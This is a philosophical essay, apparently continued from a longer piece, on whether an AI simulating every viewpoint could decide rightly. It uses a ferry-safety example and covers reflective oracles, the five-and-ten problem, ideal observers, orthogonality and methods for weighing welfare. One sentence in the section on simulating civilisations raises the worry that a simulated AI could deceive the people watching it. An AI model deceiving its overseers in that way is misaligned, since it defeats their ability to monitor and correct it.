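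An AI that must give its order at six therefore can't have a complete simulation of six o'clock in time to use it. The proof doesn't rule out a partial one. The AI might know by five that it will order the ferry to stay, since recording this takes one bit. But premise 6 is supposed to provide a complete simulation.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideally intelligent agent, considers every computable environment it might face. Each environment is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI weights these environments by Solomonoff's prior and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

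AIXI is not one of those possibilities, because no program can do exactly what AIXI does in every situation. Calculating its choices requires the prior, which no program can compute. If two AIXIs shared a harbour, neither would have the other among its hypotheses.

Replacing AIXI with a computable agent doesn't solve this, because no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence of binary digits. Given any such method, another program could run it, check which digit it gives a higher probability of coming next, and print the other one. The resulting sequence would be computable, and the method would be wrong about every digit.

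Game theory has a version of this difficulty called the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Each player picks the best strategy given their uncertainty about what strategies the others will use. The problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that includes these best strategies, so that each player gives some probability to what the others will really do. A tiny class is easy to find, for example by letting every player know everyone's strategy from the start, but then the players have nothing to learn. A larger class tends to fail because the best strategy for a player who is uncertain over the whole class is more complicated than any strategy in it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that later work mostly produced proofs that particular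 solutions were impossible.

### Reflective oracles

The way out was to let some predictions be random. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions a program can't answer alone, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to a book of answers. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. Given a machine M that always halts and prints 0 or 1, and a probability p, the oracle says whether M prints 1 with a probability greater than p:

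- if the probability is greater than p, the oracle says yes;
- if it is less than p, the oracle says no;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Now let M be a contrary machine that queries the oracle about whether M prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If q is the probability that the oracle answers yes, M prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0. If 1 − q were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2, and M prints each digit half the time.

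Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies these rules for all such machines at once. But even this oracle couldn't produce a true note for the contrary official. It makes a new random choice each time it is consulted, so a contrary machine can defy only the answer it receives, not the one the AI received earlier. A machine that could read the AI's answer would contradict it every time. The AI can therefore learn the correct odds of what the machine will do, but not which digit it will print.

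An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts. Suppose letting the ferry sail is worth 0.4 and keeping it in port is worth 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that prints 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65, and asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle returns yes, so the agent keeps the ferry in port. The agent can describe the machine in terms of a world that contains other agents consulting the same oracle about that world, without working out the two values itself.

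In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that tries to run the other to see what it will choose, both run forever. If they consult a reflective oracle instead, each chooses heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any such game, agents that use a reflective oracle in this way play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

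*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) took up a problem that *Reflective Oracles* had not addressed. It starts from the class of all environments that a program with the oracle can compute, and shows that the class contains a weighted mixture of all its members. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that a program with the oracle can also compute the best strategy for that mixture. An environment with several such agents therefore still belongs to the class they all consider. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor say that the 2016 work didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply a corrected proof. They also show that when such agents know the rules of a game and repeat it forever, their play gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

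The oracle is still imaginary, although Wyeth and colleagues show that one can be limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep improving its approximations to the oracle's answers but can't tell how good the current one is. All the agents must also consult the same oracle. Two ferries meeting in a channel can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and the oracle determines which they do. Ferries that consult different oracles might collide. So the theory shows that agents can predict one another consistently, but partly by assuming that a shared oracle already coordinates them.

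### Agents that predict themselves

The agents in this theory consult the oracle about the world and about other agents, but they treat their own acts as free choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025 by researchers mostly at Google, calls agents decoupled if they leave themselves out of what they predict. Its embedded agents instead consider whole universes that include them. They predict their own acts along with their observations and learn about themselves from evidence, as they do about everything else. The framework uses reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among those an agent considers.

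As a result, an agent's own act can be evidence about what other agents will do. Suppose two copies of the same AI control two ferries that want the same berth. If both give way, each gets 3 points, and if both press on, each gets 1. If only one presses on, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A decoupled agent presses on, because it gets more that way whatever the other does. An embedded agent takes into account that the other AI will probably make the same choice. If s is the probability that it does, giving way is worth 3s on average, and pressing on is worth s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s. Giving way is better if s is greater than 5/7, and for exact copies in the same situation s is 1.

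The agents don't need to read each other's code to reach this conclusion. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description of the second agent can reuse most of the first agent's program. A prior that favours short programs therefore assigns a higher probability to universes with similar agents.

Philosophers disagree about whether the embedded agent is reasoning well. Causal decision theory judges an act only by its effects. The agent's choice doesn't cause the other ferry to give way, so the theory still recommends pressing on. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it, and recommends giving way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* supports the evidential view.

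The paper proves that these agents eventually play what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe. The agent's predictions about what happens become accurate, but its beliefs may still be wrong about acts it never tries. For example, if it never gives way, it may never find out what the other ferry would have done.

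### Deliberating about an act one foresees

An embedded agent assigns probabilities to its own acts before it chooses. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can do this. In the 1960s Richard Taylor argued that people can't deliberate about whether to do something if they already know what they will do, since they have nothing left to decide. Tomis Kapitan applied this to theology, arguing that an omniscient being can't form intentions if forming one requires an agent to regard its act as still open. If he is right, an AI that satisfied the first six premises of the argument about simulated viewpoints couldn't make the decision in the seventh.

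Isaac Levi made the broader claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. He held that an agent can't coherently assign any probabilities to its own options while it is deciding between them. Suppose the AI is certain that it will choose rationally, and it works out that keeping the ferry in port is the only rational choice. Then it must give sailing a probability of zero, so sailing is no longer an option. A rule to choose the best option would be pointless, because only one would remain.

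Another argument for Levi's view uses bets. We can often measure how confident people are by the bets they accept. But if a bet offers the harbour master a large prize for keeping the ferry in port, he may keep it there to win the prize. The amount he would pay for the bet therefore reveals little about how likely he thought it was, before the offer, that he would keep the ferry in port.

Alan Hájek, who argues that deliberation and prediction are compatible, replies that this is a problem with using bets to measure beliefs. It doesn't show that the beliefs aren't there, just as a thermometer that warms the water doesn't show that the water had no temperature. Everyday experience also seems to support Hájek's view. A woman who has ordered coffee on 99 of her last 100 visits to a café can think, as she reads the menu, that she will probably order it today, and she may still choose tea.

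Levi's argument from rationality works only for an agent that is certain of its own rationality, and a bounded AI has good reason not to be. It may have made a mistake in its reasoning, or a fault may garble its order. It can therefore assign sailing a small probability and still compare the two options.

Taylor's claim is harder to dismiss because it concerns knowledge, but whether it applies depends on how the AI gets that knowledge. To foresee its order by simulating itself, the AI has to run the process it uses to weigh the reasons for each order. By the time the simulation produces a result, the AI has already deliberated, so its foreknowledge comes from the deliberation and can't prevent it. Taylor's problem arises if the knowledge comes from elsewhere, for instance if an engineer runs a copy of the AI and tells the AI what the copy chose. But the copy didn't receive that message, so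 the AI has new information and might choose differently.

Evidential agents face a further problem when they are certain how they will act. The probability of an outcome O given an act A is P(O and A)/P(A). If the AI is certain that the ferry won't sail, P(sailing) is zero, so the formula is undefined and the AI has no estimate of how dangerous sailing would be.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can end up with something worse than a missing estimate. The standard example is an agent that can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and gets whichever it takes. It knows its own program and the rules of the game, and it follows this procedure:

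1. Search all proofs up to some length for one showing that "if I take the five, I get x dollars" and "if I take the ten, I get y dollars", where x is greater than y.
2. If the search finds one, take the five. Otherwise, take the ten.

This looks like a sensible way to choose the larger amount. But let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get 0 dollars". With a long enough search, the agent will find a proof of P and take the five:

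1. Suppose there is a proof of P that is short enough for the agent to find. The agent then takes the five.
2. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms can prove this too, because the reasoning uses only the agent's program and the rules of the game.
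5. Löb's theorem says that if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

The statement about the ten is true in the logician's sense, but false about what the agent would get if it took the ten. The agent leaves the ten alone only because it found the proof, so the proof makes its own conclusion true. An AI that reasoned this way might prove that if the ferry sails, it will sink, and keep the ferry in port only because of that proof.

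One proposed remedy is for the agent to search, before it compares the notes, for a proof that it will not take the five and for a proof that it will not take the ten. If it finds either one, it immediately takes the note named in that proof. Some researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

If the axioms are consistent, the agent never has to carry out this threat. If it found a proof that it won't take the ten, it would take the ten, and tracing its program step by step would give a second proof, from the same axioms, that it does. The axioms would then be inconsistent, so there is no proof that it won't take the ten within the length it searches.

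This also removes the false conditional. From the rules of the game, the agent can prove that if it takes the ten, it gets 10 dollars. If it could also prove that taking the ten would get it 0 dollars, it could combine the two to prove that it won't take the ten. As long as the first search allows slightly longer proofs than the second, it would already have found that proof. So the agent finds only the correct conditionals and takes the ten.

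The remedy depends on the agent being able to prove the correct conditional, which is easy with two banknotes and much harder with a ferry and a harbour full of people. It is also dangerous if the axioms are faulty, because an AI that used them to prove that it would never send the ferry out in a gale would respond by doing so.

To choose sensibly, the agent also has to give up some of the self-knowledge that premise 6 attributes to it, since it can't prove what it will do before it does it. A proof exists, because anyone can write down every step of the agent's program up to the moment it takes the ten. But that proof is longer than any the agent searches for, and the agent couldn't finish producing it this way until it had already taken the ten.

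## From knowing every viewpoint to choosing an act

Suppose the AI knows every truth about the collision and every consequence of each order it could give. According to premise 7, this knowledge determines the right act.

If there are moral truths, premise 7 looks trivially true, because an omniscient AI knows every truth, including whether it ought to suspend the service. But simulating viewpoints doesn't explain how the AI would get this knowledge. It would find moral beliefs in the viewpoints, just as it found beliefs about the steering, and the people who hold them disagree. A defender of premise 7 has to explain how non-moral facts, including what everyone feels and wants, lead to a verdict about what to do.

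Even then, the AI might know the verdict and ignore it. Some philosophers have tried to solve both problems at once by arguing that a mind that fully understood everyone's viewpoint would come to care about everyone.

### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth's theory gets from facts to verdicts through the reactions of an imaginary judge. An act is right if and only if an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list the six traits that Firth gave this observer:

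- omniscient about non-ethical facts;
- omnipercipient, meaning able to imagine and use all this information at once;
- disinterested, so that it doesn't favour any person or thing just for being that particular one;
- dispassionate, so that emotions don't sway it;
- consistent in its judgments;
- normal in all other respects, like an average human being.

Firth left ethical facts out of the first trait because the definition would otherwise be circular. He included all other facts, rather than only the morally relevant ones, because anyone who picks out the relevant facts already has a view about what is right.

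An AI that had successfully simulated every viewpoint would have the first two traits but might lack the others. It could know how everyone felt and still favour the harbour authority because the authority built it. It also wouldn't be normal in Firth's sense, which matters because a judge with no human dispositions might not approve or disapprove of anything. If engineers gave the AI such dispositions, they would have to choose which ones. Two equally informed and impartial observers might still react differently if, for example, one cared most about suffering and the other about broken promises.

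Firth thought his theory made moral statements absolute, so that their truth didn't depend on who was speaking. Richard Brandt suggested a relativist version, which he thought would keep most of the theory's other features. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* quotes Brandt's list of merits of Firth's proposal. For example, Brandt thought the theory explained why we value advice from people who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent, and why people can agree on what an act was like but disagree on whether it was wrong.

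A common objection is that limited humans could never know how an omniscient judge would react. The same paper replies that people can predict a bat's reactions without having sonar, and can often predict an ideal observer's without being omniscient. An ideal observer would presumably disapprove of torture, and its view of a white lie seems unlikely to depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. This is a good reply, but it makes full knowledge less important, because if people can usually tell what the observer would approve of, an AI doesn't need every viewpoint to do the same.

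### Hare's archangel

R.M. Hare tried to derive the judge's preferences from its knowledge. His archangel has no human weaknesses and knows everything about the case. The argument, which Hare gave in *Moral Thinking* (1981), goes roughly as follows:

1. If I say that I ought to do something to you, I am prescribing the same act for every exactly similar case, including one in which I am in your position and have your preferences.
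2. I can't fully know how strongly you want something unless I want, equally strongly, to get it if I were in your position with your preferences.
3. An archangel who fully represents everyone's preferences therefore has a matching preference of his own for each of them.
4. The conflict between people has become a conflict among his own preferences, and he settles it as a rational person would, by satisfying them as far as possible overall.

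The archangel therefore chooses as a utilitarian, adding up everyone's preferences, weighted by strength. If the argument works, an AI that understood what the captain, the passenger and the harbour master wanted would have no further moral question to answer.

The second step is the weak one. A sober man may fully understand how desperately he will want to drive home when he is drunk tonight, and still want his friends to take his keys. Hare held that a prudent person's present preferences about a future situation should match the preferences they will have in it. But this is a requirement on what people should want, and the man can break it without lacking any knowledge. Likewise, an AI could know exactly how much the passenger wants the ferry to stay in port without itself wanting the ferry to stay there, even for the case in which the AI was the passenger.

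The first step applies only to those who make moral judgments. Hare accepted that an amoralist, who makes none, could avoid the argument without contradiction. So could an AI that predicted what everyone wanted but made no judgments about what it ought to do.

### Feeling pain as one's own

David Pearce gives a more direct argument in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an excerpt from *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He accepts that intelligence and benevolence seem unrelated at first, since some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer but don't care. He argues that these sociopaths don't know the suffering well enough, because they represent it as a fact about someone else without representing what it feels like.

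Pearce compares a full-spectrum superintelligence to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. A mind with a perfected form of this ability would feel everyone's pain as its own, so it couldn't wantonly hurt anyone. He thinks that ordinary people share the sociopath's failing to some extent. Evolution has given each of us the illusion that the world centres on us, which he regards as a mistake about the world as well as a moral fault.

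Pearce doesn't think such a mind would favour human beings as they are now. It might rebuild us as blissful "smart angels", for instance. He also allows that a digital machine without experiences could be very powerful and fill the world with happiness or misery without understanding either.

The commenter G. Gordon Worley III objected that people feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to model themselves and others. A superintelligence might model others differently and would then have no reason to empathise. The reply was that a mind without this understanding of others wouldn't count as full-spectrum. That defends the claim by making it partly a matter of definition, and it gives no reason to expect that an AI built to simulate viewpoints would be full-spectrum.

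Even an AI that did feel the passenger's fear might not help her. If the fear hurts, the AI has a reason to get rid of it, and the easiest way might be to stop simulating her. Also, if sharing the passenger's fear moved the AI to protect her, sharing the captain's hatred of the harbour master should move it to harm the harbour master. The AI can avoid this by treating the hatred as the captain's rather than its own, as someone who empathises does, but it can then treat the passenger's fear the same way and not be moved to protect her.

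In a related thought experiment, a "consciousness device" lets its user temporarily have anyone else's experiences. The user learns that some experiences feel better than others, which nobody who has had them can easily deny. The user also encounters people who think it's important to reduce suffering, people who think it's important to obey various gods, and people who think nothing is important. The religious views conflict and rest on doubtful evidence. The user can't rule out that nothing matters, but in that case reducing suffering sacrifices nothing important, and otherwise it achieves something important. If the argument is right, most agents who could reason freely with this device would end up trying to reduce suffering, at least to some extent.

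This is a wager that depends on no equally convincing view pointing the other way. The device would introduce its user to opposing views that stop short of recommending misery for everyone. Some people believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and egoists believe each person should care only about their own experiences. The thought experiment's defence against egoism is a guess that unrestricted reasoners would find egoism less convincing.

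The prediction also covers only agents whose reasoning about what is important, on any subject, can change what they do. It excludes a machine that reasons only about how to make more paperclips, however many minds that machine visits. So the device provides the knowledge, but the agent must already be built so that the knowledge can affect what it does.

### Intelligence and goals

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone can't move anyone to act. It can tell people what is true and how to get what they want, but they also need a desire. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

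Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies a similar idea to AI. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The standard formula for choosing an act makes this easy to see. Let P(o | a) be the probability of an outcome o if the agent does a, and let u(o) be the value that the agent gives to that outcome. The agent chooses the act with the highest total of

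P(o | a) × u(o), added up over all outcomes.

P contains everything the AI knows about what its orders would lead to. A second AI with the same P, but with −u in place of u, would agree with the first on every fact about the ferry and rank the options in the opposite order. Making P perfect doesn't change this, because an omniscient AI still has a P, which gives one outcome of each act a probability of 1. Hutter's AIXI has the same structure, since the rewards it pursues come from outside and its intelligence doesn't determine them.

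The thesis is only about which combinations are possible. We can't tell from the formula whether engineers would find it easier to build a kind AI or a cruel one. A critic can also deny that the formula describes full knowledge, and argue that the second AI has failed to understand that suffering is bad.

*Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, an online essay, argues that we know directly whether our own feelings are good or bad, whereas everything else might be an illusion, so these feelings are the only values with a secure basis. It adds that personal identity is an illusion, so no one has a reason to favor their own viewpoint. It concludes that a superintelligence would understand both points and so would consider the feelings of every conscious being. In the discussion below the essay, its author allows that an agent might give its own feelings perhaps 5% more weight, because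 it can't be quite certain that other people have any.

One commenter replied that people directly feel approval of fairness and equality too, so directness doesn't single out pleasure. He also pointed out that programmers already write software with preferences unrelated to pleasure or pain. Others questioned the claim about identity, arguing that even if there is no logical basis for privileging one's own viewpoint, there may be none for giving it up. One reply was that "I am more important than others" is an unsupported belief, which a rational agent should drop. But an egoist can admit that she is no more important than anyone else and still want the last seat on the coach for herself.

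Another commenter distinguished whether importance is objective from whether knowing what is important motivates action, two questions that the essay treats as one. If importance is objective, a machine that makes paperclips could discover that paperclips are unimportant, but it would stop making them only if that discovery also motivated it. Some philosophers hold that sincere moral judgments always motivate to some degree. That could be true of humans without being true of machines whose judgments don't control their actions.

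So premise 7 needs a starting value as well as facts. An engineer could supply one, such as concern for the people affected. The AI would then have to work out what is good for each of them and how to weigh one person's good against another's.

### One judge for many lives

According to the full-information account, what is good for a person is what that person would want if fully informed. An AI that had simulated every life the passenger could lead would seem well placed to tell her which was best. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the account's ideal as a bird's-eye view of our possible lives, including what it would be like to live them. But she criticizes the account, as does Sobel (1994), who argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that it is unworkable.

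The difficulty is that the value of a life to the person living it can depend on what they don't know. Suppose the passenger grew up on the island the ferry serves and is content there, partly because she has never wondered about living elsewhere. A judge who remembers ten years in a city can't have that contentment. Forgetting the city would make it possible, but then the judge couldn't compare the two lives. The order in which the judge experiences them also matters, because having lived in the city changes what island life is like.

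The judge might live each life without any memory of the others and get all the memories back at the end. But it would then look back on the island as someone who also remembers the city and perhaps a thousand other places. It must also have some temperament when it compares them, and the same memory of the island may bore an adventurous judge and comfort a timid one. Rosati's deeper objection is that people's characters shape how they react to information, so a judge who could appreciate every life would be quite unlike the passenger. The passenger could reasonably ask why the judge's preferences should settle what is good for her.

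Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits this account removes are basic to how we come to value things. Murphy compares it to the complaint that the imaginary people in John Rawls's theory of justice are too detached from any particular life to choose principles, because they don't know who they are. Loeb (1995) adds that these accounts treat information simply as a cause of desires, which is a problem because information can change what people want without improving their judgment. A vivid film of a shipwreck might put the passenger off ferries for life, while a table of accident rates with the same facts would not. Loeb concludes that philosophers should abandon the approach.

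Peter Railton's version of the account addresses part of the problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. A judge who had lived everywhere might be bored on the island but still advise the passenger to stay, because the passenger would be happy there. But to give this advice, the judge must compare the passenger's life there with her other possible lives, so the original difficulty remains.

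A more modest reply is that few decisions require comparing whole lives. To decide about tomorrow's ferry, the AI needs to know how much the passenger would mind four hours on the quay, and she has waited for boats before. The objection is convincing against the idea of a perfect judge of all possible lives. But people often compare parts of their own lives, and an AI could presumably help them do it better.

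The AI could also run each life separately, without living it itself, and let each simulated person rate their own life. It would then have to decide whether an 8 from the islander means the same as an 8 from the city-dweller. Rosati mentions Allan Gibbard's defence of an older view that comparing well-being is as much of a problem within one person's life as between people.

### Weighing one person against another

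John Harsanyi, an economist, proposed a way to weigh people's interests in the 1950s. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. The observer then chooses whatever has the highest expected value. With n people, each has a probability of 1/n, so the value of an option is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n,

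where u₁ is how good the option is for the first person, and so on. This is the average, and with a fixed number of people, the option with the highest average also has the highest sum.

Suppose the AI knows that the steering is sound and tomorrow's crossing will be safe. The passenger is still too frightened to board. If the ferry sails, she will miss a hospital appointment. If the AI suspends the service, the authority will send a coach by road four hours later, and she will arrive in time. But the captain will lose a day's pay, and the harbour master will spend the day answering complaints. On a scale from 0 to 10, the two options are worth this much to each of them:

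| | Captain | Passenger | Harbour master | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry sails | 9 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 1 |
| Service suspended | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 4 |

Harsanyi's observer lets the ferry sail, because the average is 6 if it does and 5 if it doesn't. If the AI instead made the worst-off person as well off as possible, it would suspend the service, because the lowest value is 4 without the ferry and 1 with it. Rawls defended a principle of this kind for the basic institutions of a society, not for decisions like this one. The AI has all the facts about the three people, but its decision still depends on which rule it follows.

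Harsanyi also proved a theorem that supports adding. Suppose that everyone's preferences between gambles, including the judge's, obey the usual axioms of decision theory, and that the judge is indifferent between two options whenever everyone affected is. Then the judge must rank options by a weighted sum of the individuals' values. The worst-off rule can conflict with what everyone wants. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people 10 and the other 0. Each gets 5 on average, so both prefer the toss to a guaranteed 4 each. But one of them ends up with 0 whichever way the coin lands, so a judge who looks only at the worst-off person in each result will choose the guaranteed 4.

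A supporter of the worst-off rule can answer that this is the right result. Once the coin has landed, one person has nothing, and having had a fair chance is little comfort to them. The dispute is partly about whether to judge a choice by people's prospects or by how they end up, and the AI can't settle it by learning more about either.

The sum rule's result also depends on the arbitrary scale of the ratings in the table. Economists can measure the strength of one person's preferences with gambles. If 10 stands for the best result for the passenger and 0 for the worst, a rating of 6 means that she values that outcome as much as a 60% chance of the best result and a 40% chance of the worst. But the zero and the size of each unit are arbitrary. We could double all her ratings without changing any prediction about what she would choose. Her ratings would then be 2 if the ferry sailed and 12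 if it didn't, and the sums would be 19 and 21, so the sum rule would suspend the service. It does so whenever we multiply her ratings by more than 1.6.

Changing the zero affects the worst-off rule. If we add 10 to both of the passenger's original ratings, they become 11 and 16. The sum rule still lets the ferry sail, because both sums rise by the same amount. But the lowest rating is now the harbour master's 8 if the ferry sails and the captain's 4 if it doesn't, so the worst-off rule now lets it sail too. We can add different people's ratings only if a one-point difference means the same for everyone, and to find who is worst off, we need the same rating to mean that people are equally well off.

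One solution is to score each person's better option 1 and their worse option 0. With only two options, adding the scores is the same as counting votes, and the ferry sails by two votes to one. This method doesn't account for the possibility that a missed hospital appointment matters more than a day of complaints.

Harsanyi thought that people could compare their satisfactions by imagining themselves in one another's position, because human beings share the same basic psychology. A successful simulator would have an advantage here. If there are facts about how the passenger's distress compares with the captain's, a being with Zagzebski's omnisubjectivity would know them and could put both on one scale. That would correct the numbers in the table. The simulator would still have to decide whether to go by the sum or the lowest figure, and whether every wish counts. The captain hates the harbour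 master and might enjoy his day of complaints. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences like this one on moral grounds, not because they were less real.

### An adviser that uses someone else's values

Giubilini and Savulescu avoid some of these problems by having the user supply the values. They propose an artificial moral advisor, software that would gather facts and recommend the option that best fits the user's own moral principles. Someone who cares about animals might ask it to find a suitable restaurant, and a health authority might ask which quarantine policy would work while respecting people's privacy. The software could question users who have no explicit moral theory and work out rules from their answers. It could also rank several options instead of naming one.

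Like Firth's observer, the adviser is dispassionate and consistent, and it is disinterested unless the user instructs it otherwise. But it doesn't try to know everything, because a working system has to select facts. It uses the user's values to decide which facts are relevant. Its advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Giubilini and Savulescu believe ethical relativism is wrong, but they think starting from each person's values respects that person's autonomy.

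A harbour authority that used the adviser would have to tell it whether to maximise total benefit or favour the worst-off. If the authority didn't know, the adviser could show what each rule would recommend. Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to be useful in this way. A user who asks for impartial altruism and hears that they should give away half their income may decide to give a third, or may conclude that they don't accept the principle.

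A panel of moral experts would build basic limits into the adviser to stop people from using it for bad ends. For example, it would never recommend killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that killing is occasionally justified, but they think such cases are rare enough to leave to human judgment.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that such conflicts are rare. A limit against racial discrimination might clash with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, and a limit against all violence would rule out tackling an armed attacker. Their main objection, drawn from psychology, is that people don't have a stable set of values to enter into the software. What people judge to be right varies with the situation and how someone describes it, and it can change quickly, for example after they watch the video of George Floyd's murder. Liu and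 colleagues regard this variability as a useful part of moral thinking, not simply a defect for software to correct, because people need to respond to new situations.

This is a serious problem for a system that records a user's values once and applies them for years. It is less serious for one that asks again each time, which Giubilini and Savulescu also describe. But someone who answers differently on Monday and Tuesday still has to decide which answer to act on. Liu and colleagues also cite the worry that people who hand their moral reasoning to software may get worse at it.

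### Sampling the philosophy of simulated civilisations

If humans can't agree on values, an AI might look to other civilisations for help. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* is an interview with Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and on the philosophy of AI safety. It covers his concern that AI systems may become much better at mathematics and science than at philosophy. In an online discussion, Dai suggested that a civilisation with enormous computing power but little philosophical skill could simulate many different civilisations and study the philosophical conclusions they reached.

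Dai would first store everything in a secure database and use simple programs to collect statistics, rather than read the civilisations' arguments, because some might be dangerously persuasive. The statistics might show what share of the civilisations thought they had solved ethics, how many groups their solutions fell into, and whether certain kinds of species favoured certain answers. He would decide which ideas were safe to examine only after this step. He thinks that even millions of such simulations would use few resources compared with what a philosophical mistake could waste.

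The idea is close to premise 1, with whole civilisations in place of single observers. Critics objected that a civilisation able to do this safely would probably have learned some philosophy along the way. They added that if it could trust an AI to recognise good reasoning in the simulations, it could perhaps ask the AI to do the reasoning itself. Dai answered that simulations might reveal mistakes that no one following a single line of thought would notice. Another critic warned that a simulated civilisation might build its own AI, which could deceive the people watching. Dai would stop each simulation before that happened, but the critic doubted that anyone could recognise the right moment.

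Counting conclusions also has the problem that counting witnesses had. A hundred passengers who repeat what the captain said add nothing to his report. If a thousand civilisations agree about ethics because evolution gave them all the same bias, their agreement is little better than one civilisation's opinion. The AI can't tell how much the agreement is worth without knowing how often such civilisations get ethics right, which it has no way to check. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog is fairly hopeful about using AI for philosophy but says the biggest part of the challenge is that we generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions. And if there are no moral truths, the statistics would describe only what various creatures come to value.

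The simulations might also contain real suffering. If so, a civilisation that ran them to work out ethics would be creating wars and famines before it knew whether doing so was wrong.

### The authority of an idealised self

The AI might instead tell each person what they would value if they knew more and reasoned better. On one popular view, something is valuable for a person because they would value it under those conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been drawn to this view but has also set out some of the main doubts about it.

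Simple cases support the view that what matters to a person is what he would care about if he were fully informed. A man who dotes on a puppy would lose interest if he learned that it was an unconscious robot, so it seems wrong to say that the robot's welfare matters to him. But a fully informed version of him would be far stranger than a version who had learned only that fact. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate machines that compute something Carlsmith can't understand, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has gone wrong as it grew.

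An independent moral truth could settle this, but the view leaves no room for one. As *Against Utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's paper, explains, its supporters usually think that the idealised response makes something valuable and doesn't merely detect that it is. They therefore have to say which process of idealisation counts, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of choosing one:

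- Full information may not be enough. People might end up with different values if they learned the same facts in a different order, and facts alone don't resolve a conflict between two things that a person wants for their own sake.
- The person's present opinion about how to improve themselves may be confused or mistaken, and it was supposed to be among the things that the process could correct.
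- The improved person's opinion can't settle it either, because almost any process could pass that test. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

The usual reply is that all reasonable processes might lead to similar values, or at least to values that overlap a lot. For example, hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith would devote his life to eating bricks. He accepts that this partial agreement is useful, but thinks his idealised selves can only advise him. What he would want under other conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

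If Carlsmith is right, the captain could reject an AI's advice about what his fully informed self would choose. That matters little if the steering is broken, since no version of himself that he would take seriously wants to drown his passengers. But suppose the steering works, and the AI tells him that a wiser version of himself would give up a day's pay so that the passenger could reach her appointment. He can ask how the AI made that version wiser, and whether he wants to become like that version.

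## Deciding with only some of the viewpoints

In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), Frank Jackson describes a doctor, Jill, who has to treat her patient John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which. She should clearly give drug A. But an omniscient doctor would never give it, because she would know which of the other two was the cure.

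An agent that lacks some of the facts therefore can't decide well by imitating one that has them all. Jill knows that the omniscient doctor would give B or C, but if she guesses between them, she has an even chance of killing John. Asking what an ideal observer would approve of doesn't help her either, if the observer judges acts by their actual results. Choosing the act most likely to be best would also lead her to guess between B and C, since each has a probability of 1/2 of being the best and A is certainly not the best.

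Expected value gives the sensible answer, which is drug A. Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, partial relief is worth 8, and John's death is worth −1,000. Then drug A has an expected value of about 8, and B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495.

### Whether "ought" follows the facts or the evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether Jill ought to give drug A. Objectivists, such as G.E. Moore, hold that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, so Jill ought to give whichever drug is the cure. Perspectivists hold that it depends on what the agent believes or has evidence for, so Jill ought to give A. *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter, 2011) defends the evidence-based version. If only beliefs counted, people could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth.

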